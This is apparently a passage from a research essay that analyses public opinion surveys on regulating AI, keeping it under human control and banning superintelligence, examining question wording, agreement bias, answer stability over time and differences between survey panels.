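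YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 Americans online from 31 March to 2 April 2026 and found that 75% wanted more regulation of AI, including 48% who wanted much more, while 4% wanted less. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) found 66% in favour of more regulation and 12% in favour of less. In the Institute's survey, 73% favoured heavy regulation, which is in the same range as these results, so the survey probably did not create the demand for regulation by priming respondents with talk of extreme risks.

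But these polls don't confirm the finding that 30% would never allow superhuman AI, because their questions are about AI in general. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, yet very few think its development should stop completely, and most want it to slow down. Someone can hold this view and still oppose superhuman AI forever, since the AI they want to keep may be the kind that finds new medicines.

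The polls agree much less about who should be in charge of AI. In the Institute's survey, international scientific organisations came first, closely followed by national regulatory agencies, then independent scientific organisations and AI companies. In the Gallup survey, 54% wanted the government to make rules, 53% wanted companies to agree on shared rules, and 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release. In the Fox News poll, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

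Independent experts do well whenever they are an option. When they aren't, the result depends on the question. A narrow majority chose the government in the Gallup survey, where people could pick more than one rule-maker, but no single body reached 30% in the Fox News poll. All the options are human, so switching from one to another is not a change of view on whether humans should decide.

Evidence from other countries is thinner and mostly older. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a KPMG study in which 71% of people across 17 countries said that regulating AI is necessary, and a separate survey in which 62% of British adults wanted laws on its use. Confidence that the government can regulate AI varied far more, from 45% in Britain and 49% in the United States to 86% in China. People in many countries therefore seem to want AI regulated, but in 2023 few of those respondents can have had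 superhuman AI in mind.

### How much the concern matters to people

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked the most direct question about human control in a poll in autumn 2026. About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About as many said the same of protecting workers.

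Respondents could call as many goals important as they liked, the same problem that led so many of Coleman's respondents to call preventing extinction the very highest priority. Still, only about half gave such a high rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. So human control ranks above the usual reasons for moving fast, at least among goals for AI policy.

AI ranks lower when people compare it with everything else the government does. Navigator Research found in October 2026 that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but that it remains secondary to issues like inflation and the economy. This ranking covers AI as a whole, including data centres, jobs and children's safety, so the priority people give to human control alone must be lower still.

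Asking people whether AI would decide their vote would be a harder test, but a low figure would be hard to interpret, because voters who care a great deal about controlling AI have no reason to let it decide their vote if they see no difference between the candidates. Few respondents in the AP-NORC poll thought either major party has an advantage in handling AI. In the Annenberg survey, 24% thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about as well or as badly as Donald Trump, the largest share for any of eight policy areas.

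Researchers can also measure how much an issue is on people's minds by seeing whether they bring it up themselves. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults, in an open question, to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting, an estimated 9% of the public would name AI, far fewer than would name climate change (58%), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) or asteroids and other cosmic events (25%). The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, had earlier asked the same kind of question and found that 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI.

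When YouGov gave British respondents a list of possible causes in 2023, about 17% chose AI. Most respondents seem to have picked two causes rather than three, which should have lowered the figure for each. The figure for climate change did fall, to 38%, but the figure for AI rose. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until they see it listed, or may think of it but worry about looking silly. If some people do keep quiet for that reason, the open question would underestimate how many hold the belief.

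Prompting can affect probability estimates even more. Elsey and Moss mention an earlier American survey by their organisation, Rethink Priorities, in which the median estimate was a 15% chance that AI causes extinction before 2100. That is three times the median Coleman's team found in the United States in 2022 for extinction from all causes, even though their question covered a longer period. Extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. The two surveys used different samples, but a question about AI probably also leads people to imagine a scenario they otherwise overlook.

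The 9% also reflects what British people expected in the summer of 2024 rather than what they wanted, and the share may well be higher now.

### A study in which most people weren't worried

In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Guingrich and Graziano asked Americans whether they agreed with statements about AI's effects on themselves and on society. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will end in disaster.) Most respondents said they were not worried about AI at all. The researchers conclude that most people disagree with the extreme negative views and are more optimistic than not.

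*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of 402 participants recruited through the survey site Prolific in June 2023. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering. A majority disagreed with "I worry that AI will take over the world" and with "I worry that AI is very bad". Lonelier or more neurotic people tended to have less favourable views of AI, and people more familiar with technology had more favourable ones.

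Much has happened since 2023, but opinion was not uniformly calm even then. A month later, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Axios reports that three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Many people could truthfully agree with that statement without worrying that it will happen.

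The study is therefore good evidence that few people in 2023 feared an AI takeover, but weaker evidence about what they wanted. A respondent who is sure that humans will always be able to switch AI off could disagree with both statements and still care strongly about keeping that ability.

More people seem to worry now. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 45% were concerned that AI will end the human race and 38% were not, although only 18% were very concerned. The surveys used different samples and wordings, so their results can't be used to establish how much opinion has changed.

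### Harm, companies, jobs and human decisions

Someone who wants strict limits on AI may fear that it will hurt people, distrust the companies that build it, worry about jobs, or want humans to keep making the important decisions. Only the last is clearly a preference about control. A preference for keeping one's own job counts under every individualist view, including Parfit's Success Theory, but it has little to do with the fate of humanity.

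The Institute's survey separates these motives poorly. Respondents rated six reasons for not developing superhuman AI. Five scored between 64% and 66%: potential extinction, systems that become impossible to control, the replacement of human decision-making, the concentration of power, and systems that improve themselves beyond human intervention. The sixth, the transformation of human society and values, scored 61%. Respondents may find these reasons about equally good, or they may have rated each one according to their general opinion of AI.

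The rating scale was also confusing. It ran from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad", and 23% of respondents placed human extinction on the "bad" side. Some of them may have meant that extinction would be bad.

Polls give a clearer picture when people rate their worry about each outcome separately. In the YouGov survey, each respondent rated ten concerns chosen at random from a list of 15 and answered a separate question about the end of humanity. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that asked which consequences of AI are a high risk.

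| Possible result of AI | Very concerned (YouGov) | High risk (ABC, Post and Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | – |
| People unable to make their own decisions without AI | – | 62% |
| Loss of jobs | 45% | 65% |
| More power for technology companies | 46% | – |
| More economic inequality | – | 54% |
| Human extinction | 18% | 33% |

About three times as many people are very concerned about losing human oversight as about extinction, so fear of extinction can't be the main reason people want oversight. The two questions about decisions differ slightly, since YouGov's is about who decides, while the other is about people becoming so dependent on AI that they can no longer think for themselves, which might concern a teacher because of her pupils' homework.

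Smaller harms could still explain why people want oversight. In the YouGov survey, only 23% trusted AI at least a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and more than half expected it to still be worse than professionals in ten years at making complex ethical decisions and at judging court cases. On decisions about deadly force, 53% trusted military leaders more and 3% trusted AI systems more. People who think AI makes worse decisions than humans have an instrumental reason to leave those decisions to humans.

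SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) reports a University of Zurich study in which more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States worried more about everyday harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than about existential threats. In the Annenberg surveys, 69% expected AI to harm privacy and data security, and 58% expected it to harm employment. Respondents who want regulation may want it because of these harms.

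An April 2025 poll of 2,527 registered voters asked in a single question whether the government should regulate AI and why. Rowland reports in *Most Americans Want Government To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* that 33% thought AI threatens humanity and the government must regulate it. Another 31% also thought the government must regulate AI, but expected it to eliminate many jobs without threatening humanity. Nearly half of the support for regulation in this poll therefore came from people who rejected the idea that AI threatens humanity. However, none of the answers mentioned privacy, distrust of companies or a wish to keep humans in charge, so people with those motives had to choose the closest answer or say they were unsure.

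Worries about jobs may also affect answers to other questions, since CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other respects. Distrust of AI companies is just as widespread. In May 2026, CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reported that large majorities think these companies promote the technology to gain more power and to replace human workers. A respondent who says that AI must stay under human control may mean that a few billionaires must not remain in control of it.

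Pollsters could separate these motives by changing one feature at a time. To measure distrust of companies, they could describe the same system to two groups, telling one that a company runs it and the other that a public agency does. To measure worry about jobs, they could say in one version that everyone's income is guaranteed. Finally, they could compare a system that people can overrule with one that they can't, describing both as safe, publicly run and equally good at making decisions. A respondent who believed the description and objected only to the system that people can't overrule would probably value human control for its own sake.

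## Tests of wording and argument in polls about AI

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, the think tank for which YouGov had polled voters in July 2023, asked the same survey sample several questions about AI regulation in different ways to test whether preferences held when the wording changed. The institute advocates AI regulation. Its *New Polling* (2026) describes its work as educating policymakers and the public about an urgent need for public oversight of the technology.

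The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the results of a survey of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June through online panels that people volunteer for. The institute weighted the answers to match the electorate and gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks. It puts the margin of error at 4.2 percentage points. In 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word, and it says the results were close, so the panels are probably less of a concern than the questions.

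### Guardrails, a ban or no regulation

Each main question offered two of three approaches. Under "no regulation", there would be no requirements specific to AI systems, and users would be solely responsible for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety measures into their most advanced models, including some to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. A "ban" would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research has proved they would be safe.

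| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% guardrails, 8% no regulation | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation | 19% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% guardrails, 21% ban | 13% |

Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to guardrails, although the description of the ban was nearly identical.

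The whole table could come from a population in which nobody changes their mind, even though opinion looks unstable. Suppose 42% of voters like guardrails best, then a ban, then no regulation. Another 21% put the ban first and guardrails second, 9% put guardrails first and no regulation second, and 8% put no regulation first and the ban last. The remaining 20% can't decide between a ban and no regulation, but about a third of them choose guardrails when that is an option. When the choice is between a ban and no regulation, the ban gets 42 + 21 = 63% and no regulation gets 9 + 8 = 17%. When the choice is between a ban and guardrails, only the 21% who put the ban first choose it. These preferences also match the other figures in the table to within a point.

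Other breakdowns would fit the totals too, and the totals can't show which is correct. But they aren't evidence that anyone was inconsistent, because a person can choose an option over one alternative and reject it for another without changing their mind about it.

None of the three central questions in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) mentions slower innovation, lost medical advances or competition from China, although the institute says they presented regulation with the counterargument. The guardrails option also names two frightening things that guardrails would prevent. For both reasons, the 78% is probably too high. The guardrails option includes keeping AI under human control, so the 66% who preferred it to a ban were not voting against control.

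A parallel set of questions concerned data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to keep data centres out of their community, compared with 38% when the alternative was one whose AI systems had guardrails. This 19-point drop is less than half the drop for the ban on more powerful AI, perhaps because many people object to a data centre's noise or its use of water and electricity, which no rule about AI models would change.

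### Eight questions about oversight

The institute also compares eight questions about federal oversight, where support ranged from 59% to 78%, and concludes that support persists across framings. But the questions mostly cover different policies, so the range reflects people's views of each policy as well as the effect of wording. The institute says it gave separate random groups different versions of the questions on several topics, but its published results don't list group sizes, so it is unclear which comparisons are experiments.

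Two questions about a formal safety review before companies release advanced models come closest to testing the effect of question format, and they produced similar results. When respondents read an argument from each side and were asked whether they supported or opposed the review, 65% were in favour and 19% against. When respondents were asked to choose between such a review and relying mostly on companies to test their own models, 68% chose the review and 20% the companies.

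Two questions about testing gave less similar results. In one, 59% supported the government working with AI companies so that its own experts could test models for national security risks. In the other, 71% supported a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release. Democrats account for much of the difference. Their support was 56% on the first question and 72% on the second, compared with 65% and 72% among Republicans. Some Democrats may have wanted the tests but not wanted the Trump administration to run them. If so, their answers reflected both a preference about dangerous AI and a preference about who should have power over it.

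### The off switch and agreement bias

The institute's most popular proposal was a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, with 86% in favour, 6% against and 9% unsure. Support was 88% among Democrats, 83% among Republicans and 74% among voters under 35. The institute asked about the switch only once, as an agree-or-disagree statement, so it did not measure whether different wording would change the answers. Almost as many people, 84%, agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it.

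Questions that ask people whether they agree with a statement are open to agreement bias, also called acquiescence. Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes, because they want to be polite or finish quickly, or because the statement makes them think of reasons in its favour. A pollster can measure the bias by giving the opposite statement to another random group. Suppose the original statement is that AI should have an off switch, a share *a* of respondents agree with anything, and a share *p* of the others want the switch. Ignoring people who are unsure, the share who agree that there should be a switch is *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*, and the share who agree that there need not be one is *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*). The two shares add up to 1 + *a*. If 86% agreed with the original and 24% with its opposite, *a* would be 10%, and 84% of the other respondents would want the switch.

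Agreement bias alone is unlikely to have produced this majority. Only 6% disagreed, so 80% of respondents would have to be people who agree with any statement for opinion among the rest to be evenly divided.

A more serious weakness is that the statement mentions no drawbacks. The institute notes that an off switch could mean restricting the hardware AI needs, withdrawing access to a model or cutting power to a data centre, and that it didn't specify which. Respondents also didn't learn who would control the switch, or what would happen to a hospital that depended on the system if it were switched off. The 86% shows that people like the idea of being able to stop AI, but not what they would give up for it.

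The effect of question format is clearest in the answers to two questions about similar policies. 82% agreed that AI smarter than humans should not be built until companies can control it, which is quite close to supporting a temporary ban, yet only 21% chose a temporary ban over guardrails. If the same people answered both questions, at least 61% agreed with the statement but did not choose the ban. Those answers can be consistent, because the ban covers any system more powerful than today's, and respondents may expect companies to demonstrate control through guardrails. Even so, campaigners and their opponents could give very different impressions of the same voters by quoting only the figure that suits them.

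### Why some polls find majorities for a ban

The institute concludes from its 2026 survey that most voters want AI deployed safely and do not want an outright ban. This seems to conflict with its earlier work. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports on a September 2023 YouGov survey of 1,118 voters for the institute, in which 63% agreed that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know.

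A newer poll found even more support. In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has established safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office. Common Dreams reports that 68% of those polled supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, with majorities of Democrats (72%), independents (70%) and Republicans (63%) in favor.

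In a Politico poll the same month, 48% of Americans favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing it, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

| Poll | Proposal | Alternative | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the institute, September 2023 | Regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence | Disagree | 63% | 16% |
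| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No systems more powerful than today's until proven safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No systems more powerful than today's until proven safe | Guardrails | 21% | 66% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | Oppose | 68% | 25% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause on more advanced models | Continue development | 48% | 31% |

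The proposals differ in what they would stop. The 2023 question and the Sanders bill are about superintelligence, while the institute's 2026 ban covers anything more powerful than existing systems. A voter who wants better medical AI but no superintelligence could support the bill and reject the ban.

The proposed bans also differ in how long they would last. The institute's ban would end once research had shown more powerful systems to be safe, but the bill would prohibit superintelligence permanently. The 2023 question is less clear. PC Gamer describes it as asking whether regulation should aim at "delaying" superintelligence, and elsewhere as asking whether regulation should prevent it. Someone who wants another twenty years to prepare could agree with delaying superintelligence but not with preventing it.

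The bill combines two measures, so anyone who wanted the pause but not the permanent ban had to accept or reject both. The pause would also end once there are safety rules, which is what supporters of guardrails want. Many of the 68% may therefore prefer guardrails to a ban. The bill's definition of superintelligence may also have increased support, if respondents read something like it. Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* explains that the definition covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability and also systems capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Few voters would want to permit the second kind.

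The questions probably differ most in the alternatives they offered. The share who chose a ban over guardrails in 2026, 21%, is 42 points below the 63% of 2023 and 47 points below the 68%. In the institute's own 2026 survey, support for the same ban differed by 42 points depending on the alternative. So the alternatives alone could account for all of the 42-point gap and about nine-tenths of the 47-point gap.

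This estimate assumes that people who could only agree or disagree compared the proposal with having no rules. Some will have compared it with moderate rules, so the other differences between the questions must explain more. The exact match of 42 points is also partly luck, because those other differences may have cancelled out. A ban on superintelligence should be more popular than a ban on all progress because it is narrower, but a permanent ban should be less popular than a temporary one. Similarly, 64% of people in the Future of Life Institute's poll were against superhuman AI, but only 30% would never allow it.

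Events may have changed opinion between June and September, but they can't explain why Politico's respondents were much less enthusiastic than Data for Progress's in the same month. Politico's poll offered two courses of action, and about a fifth of respondents chose neither.

Polling by the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, found a similar preference for regulation over a ban. The Greek Courier (2026) reports that Americans preferred regulating AI to banning further research by 62% to 18%, close to the AI Policy Institute's 66% to 21%. But when the choice was between a ban and unregulated development, only 30% chose the ban and 34% chose unregulated development, compared with 63% and 17% in the AI Policy Institute's survey. The difference may be due to wording, since Searchlight's ban on further research sounds much harsher than the AI Policy Institute's temporary ban on more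 powerful systems. Whether people prefer a ban to unregulated development seems to depend heavily on what the ban would stop.

### What arguments change

Pollsters can change the alternatives to test how people rank policies, and can present opponents' arguments to test whether people keep their ranking after hearing them.

Opponents of AI regulation most often argue that it would let China overtake the United States. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. This support weakened when the poll mentioned that China could become the world leader in AI, but those who preferred rapid development remained a minority. The AI Policy Institute tested the same argument in 2024, and TIME reports that a large majority of voters were sceptical of it.

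University of Maryland researchers (2025) had respondents weigh arguments for and against regulating AI before giving their own view, which makes theirs the closest of these studies to a deliberative exercise. Respondents were receptive to the claim that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals then before Congress and a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. This is better evidence of an informed preference than a telephone poll that gives people ten seconds to think, but respondents read the arguments on their own. In a full deliberative poll, a random sample would also question experts and discuss the matter before answering again, and researchers would measure the effect of deliberation against a comparison group that had done none of this.

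### Human-like language

Some critics say that writers mislead the public by describing AI in human terms, such as "thinks" or "hallucinates". If they are right, polls that mention AI systems "evading" control may overstate how much people care about control by prompting them to imagine a rebellious machine.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether human-like language changes how people see AI. Participants, recruited on the survey site Prolific, answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of seven or eight pages. The researchers randomly assigned people to read about either language models, the systems behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, like those that suggest films, in a version with human-like language or one without. The human-like version told readers that nobody fully understands how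 the models think and make decisions, while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. A fifth group read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. After the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, 815 participants remained, 97 of whom had read the warnings.

To measure beliefs about loss of control, the researchers asked how far people agreed with statements such as the claim that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. They analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which express how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The data favoured the hypothesis that human-like language had no effect on these beliefs, both for recommendation systems alone and for recommendation systems and language models combined. The result was inconclusive for language models alone, which matter more here.

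The warnings made people's view of AI's overall effect on society less positive, and the data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change. The warnings also lowered confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37. The result for loss of control was again inconclusive, so it is unclear whether even pages of explicit warnings changed what people believed about it.

The researchers used different statements about control before and after the reading. When they compare one group's answers before and after the warnings, the new wording could hide a change in belief or be mistaken for one. The comparison between human-like and plain language is not biased by this, since all the groups got the same statements. The questions about safety testing also changed between the two rounds, so the finding about AI's effect on society is the most trustworthy of the three.

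Hou and colleagues conclude that what a text says may matter more than whether it uses human-like language. This is mildly reassuring about the wording of polls, but a single-session study can't show the effects of years of exposure to such language. The study also measured what people expect rather than what they want.

### A public event at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then the physics teacher Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on surveys taken before and after the event.

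Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 129 completed the first survey and 113 the second. The researchers could match the answers of 89 people who had completed both. The researchers asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity if companies can develop it largely unimpeded. Participants chose from seven ranges of probability. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of 89) gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one the second time and 6 a lower one.

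| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who knew less beforehand changed their answers more, as one would expect if they were learning something. Only ten people described themselves as experts, and only two of them changed their answer, which is too few to say much about.

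Participants also said whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, or by two or three people. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%, or by about eleven people. Coleman's team barely changed people's priorities by teaching them to reason about probabilities, so a speaker who argues directly about AI may be able to do more, although agreeing more strongly with a statement is much easier than ranking extinction above healthcare.

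The audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing why AI might kill everyone, and their answers to the priority statement show how unusual they were. Other researchers had used the same wording. In the 2023 national poll 70% agreed with the statement, and in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates about 40% did. Agreement in this audience before the talk was 53 points higher than among the undergraduates. The wording can't explain that difference, though opinion may have changed in the intervening two years.

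The study had no comparison group that attended a different talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report a higher risk after hearing a speaker argue for one, and that those who completed the surveys may differ from the rest of the audience. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if they left because the talk had annoyed them, the matched results overstate its effect. One of the researchers was also the speaker. The study shows that a willing audience can raise its estimate of the danger within about an hour. It does not show how long the change lasts, whether the general public would react the same way, or whether anyone came to care more about the outcome.

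### No settled preference, or several

When answers change with the wording, respondents may have had no settled preference and made up an answer on the spot. Or they may have several preferences, and each wording brings out a different one. An individualist would discount the answers in the first case and count all of the preferences in the second.

When a respondent's answer changes with the question, considering whether the change in the question should have mattered to him can help show whether he has a settled view. Suppose a voter agrees on Monday that superintelligence should be banned, then chooses guardrails over a ban on Tuesday. If on both days he would rank guardrails first, a ban second and no regulation last, his view is settled, and the pollsters asked about different parts of the same ranking. If he supports requiring tests of AI until he hears that the requirement may help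 China, he probably wants both safety and American leadership, and the new wording reminded him of the second. But if he ranks a ban first only when the pollster lists it first, he has no settled view of it.

Most of the shifts in these polls are consistent with people having settled views. The large shifts came when pollsters changed the alternative or the severity of the ban, which should both affect a sensible person's answer. The argument about China weakened support for limits without reversing it, which suggests that people were weighing one concern against another. Human-like language, which shouldn't matter, seems to have had little effect. By contrast, the surveys on extinction gave very different results when little more than the order of the questions changed. People may have firmer views on regulating a technology they use than on the end of humanity.

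This is evidence that most people have real preferences about AI policy, but it is not proof. Totals from different samples can look consistent even if many individuals answer at random, because random answers in opposite directions cancel out. Researchers could test this better by asking the same people twice to rank a permanent ban, a temporary ban, guardrails and no regulation, changing the order and wording the second time. They could then count how many people kept their ranking.

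If the rankings turn out to be stable, an individualist still can't learn from a single percentage how many people's preferences a given policy would frustrate. On the breakdown that fits the institute's figures, building more powerful AI without any rules would give 63% of voters the outcome they like least. Building it under strict guardrails would deny 21% their first choice, a ban, and another 8% theirs, no regulation. But policies are mostly means to an end. Someone who switches from a ban to guardrails may have wanted people to remain able to stop the machines all along, and may only have changed her mind about how much it takes to ensure that.

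## Repeated surveys on human control of AI

Surveys that question a different sample each time can track overall public opinion, but they can't show whether individuals kept their views. If 63% of one sample want to ban AI smarter than humans this year and 63% of another sample want the same next year, for example, as many people may have turned against the ban as came round to it.

### What equal percentages can hide

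The table shows two groups of 100 people who answer the question twice, a year apart. In the first group, everyone has a view and keeps it. In the second, nobody has a view, and each person answers at random both times, with a 63% chance of "support" and a 37% chance of "oppose".

| Answers in the first and second year | Everyone keeps their view | Everyone answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Support, then support | 63 | 40 |
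| Support, then oppose | 0 | 23 |
| Oppose, then support | 0 | 23 |
| Oppose, then oppose | 37 | 14 |
| Total support in the first year | 63 | 63 |
| Total support in the second year | 63 | 63 |

A pollster can tell these groups apart by interviewing the same people again, but not by drawing a new sample every year. The pollster still has to allow for chance agreement, since 54 people in the second group gave the same answer twice without having a view.

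Building the banned AI would frustrate 63 people's preferences in the first group and nobody's in the second. In an intermediate case, people have real views but change them. If 20 supporters become convinced opponents and 20 opponents become convinced supporters, the ban has 63 real supporters in both years. An individualist could count all 63, but would have less reason to expect today's supporters to still object when the technology arrives.

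In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse examined how common random answers are. He used a survey that interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 people were on the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Suppose a share *s* of people have a fixed opinion and the rest flip a coin. The share who give the same answer twice is then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. If that is 13 in 20, *s* is 30%, and the other 70% have no settled opinion.

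Converse had another reason to suspect that answers were random. If people gradually change their minds, their 1956 answers should predict their 1958 answers better than their 1960 answers. But the 1956 answers on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business predicted both about equally well. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague questions, which people with settled views may interpret differently from one interview to the next. If he is right, surveys measure many stable preferences badly, and an individualist should not dismiss those preferences.

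Among the surveys of AI opinion, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's comes closest to Converse's method, because the center interviewed the same people twice. A third interview would help to show why the correlation between their answers was only 0.64. Suppose answers in the second and third interviews also had a correlation of 0.64. If people's views are fixed and their answers vary only by chance, the correlation between the first and third interviews should be 0.64 too, because chance variation doesn't build up. If people are changing their minds, the changes should accumulate and lower that correlation to about 0.64 × 0.64, or 0.41.

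The Annenberg question was about what people expect from AI, not who should control it. Kestin and Soares also compared each person's earlier and later answers, but only over one evening, and Hou's participants answered twice in a single session. The longer series on AI compare one year's total with another's, so they can show whether overall opinion has changed but not how many people changed their answers.

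### Support for bans in the AIMS survey

The Sentience Institute, which studies how people regard AI systems that might have minds, began its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of Americans in 2021. It questioned 3,500 people in total, across one round that year and two in 2023. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings or other experiences.

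*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a later round, in which the institute surveyed 1,099 adults in November and December 2024. Ipsos and other commercial panels recruited them to match the census in age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. Support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024.

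The 62% and 69% figures are both from 2023, and presumably differ because the institute worded the question differently in that year's two rounds. The gap between them is almost as large as the rise from 2021 to 2024, so comparing 2021's 58% with the 69% from 2023 would greatly overstate the change.

With about 1,100 people in each round, chance alone can easily produce a difference of four percentage points between two rounds, so neither step in the series is convincing by itself. The total rise of eight points, however, is probably real.

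The rise may still not mean that more people want a ban. For agree-or-disagree questions, the institute excludes "no opinion" answers from its percentages. Suppose that 46 out of 100 people support the ban, 34 oppose it and 20 have no opinion. The institute would report 46 out of 80, or 58%. If 10 opponents then switched to "no opinion", it would report 46 out of 70, or 66%, even though the number of supporters had not changed. Opinion has probably not moved exactly this way, but some of the rise could come from opponents who became less certain.

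Wanting a ban on sentient AI also differs from wanting human control of AI. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves to be treated with respect, so some people may want the ban to keep machines from suffering. Others may fear that a sentient machine would stop obeying people. Distrust may matter too, since *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that support for strong measures such as bans and milder ones such as slowing down AI depends on how much people trust the government, the AI industry and AI systems, and on how risky they think AI is.

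The question about AI smarter than humans is more closely related to human control, but the 63% figure is for a single year. YouGov's 2023 poll on preventing superintelligence and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey produced nearly the same figure. The questions differ so much that this may be a coincidence rather than a sign of stable opinion. Pauketat mentions that the Sentience Institute repeated the AIMS survey in 2025 but doesn't give the results.

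### How volunteers on Prolific differ

In late 2024 the Sentience Institute also asked 1,510 Americans on the survey site Prolific the AIMS questions. It used the site's "representative sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. Answers differed significantly between this sample and the main one on 82% of the questions. Support for banning sentient AI was 66% in the main sample and 57% on Prolific.

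If the institute had used only Prolific in 2024, its series would have been 58%, 62% and 57%. Support would have appeared to fall back to where it started, although it was still rising in the samples Ipsos recruited. Changing the survey site can therefore produce a false trend as large as the real one.

People on Prolific had much more experience with AI. Pauketat and colleagues found that 64% had talked with an AI system or robot, compared with 29% of the main sample. The Prolific participants were also more liberal, less religious and better educated, and far fewer had high incomes. Researchers could try to correct for these differences by giving more weight to, for example, religious people who rarely use AI.

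To find out whether this would work, the researchers split the gap between the two samples' averages into a part explained by their different make-up and a part that isn't (a decomposition). On an index of how threatening people find AI, the main sample averaged 4.72 and the Prolific sample 4.47. Given their backgrounds and experience with AI, the Prolific respondents should have scored about 0.10 higher than the main sample, but they scored 0.25 lower. Adjusting for these characteristics would therefore widen the gap to 0.35. On an index of caution about sentient AI, the same characteristics explained less than a tenth of the gap. Perhaps people who enjoy online studies are more relaxed about technology in ways that nobody measured.

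The main sample came from commercial panels, which people also choose to join, so it is an imperfect standard. But it matched the census more closely, particularly in education, and there is no obvious reason it would overstate people's worries.

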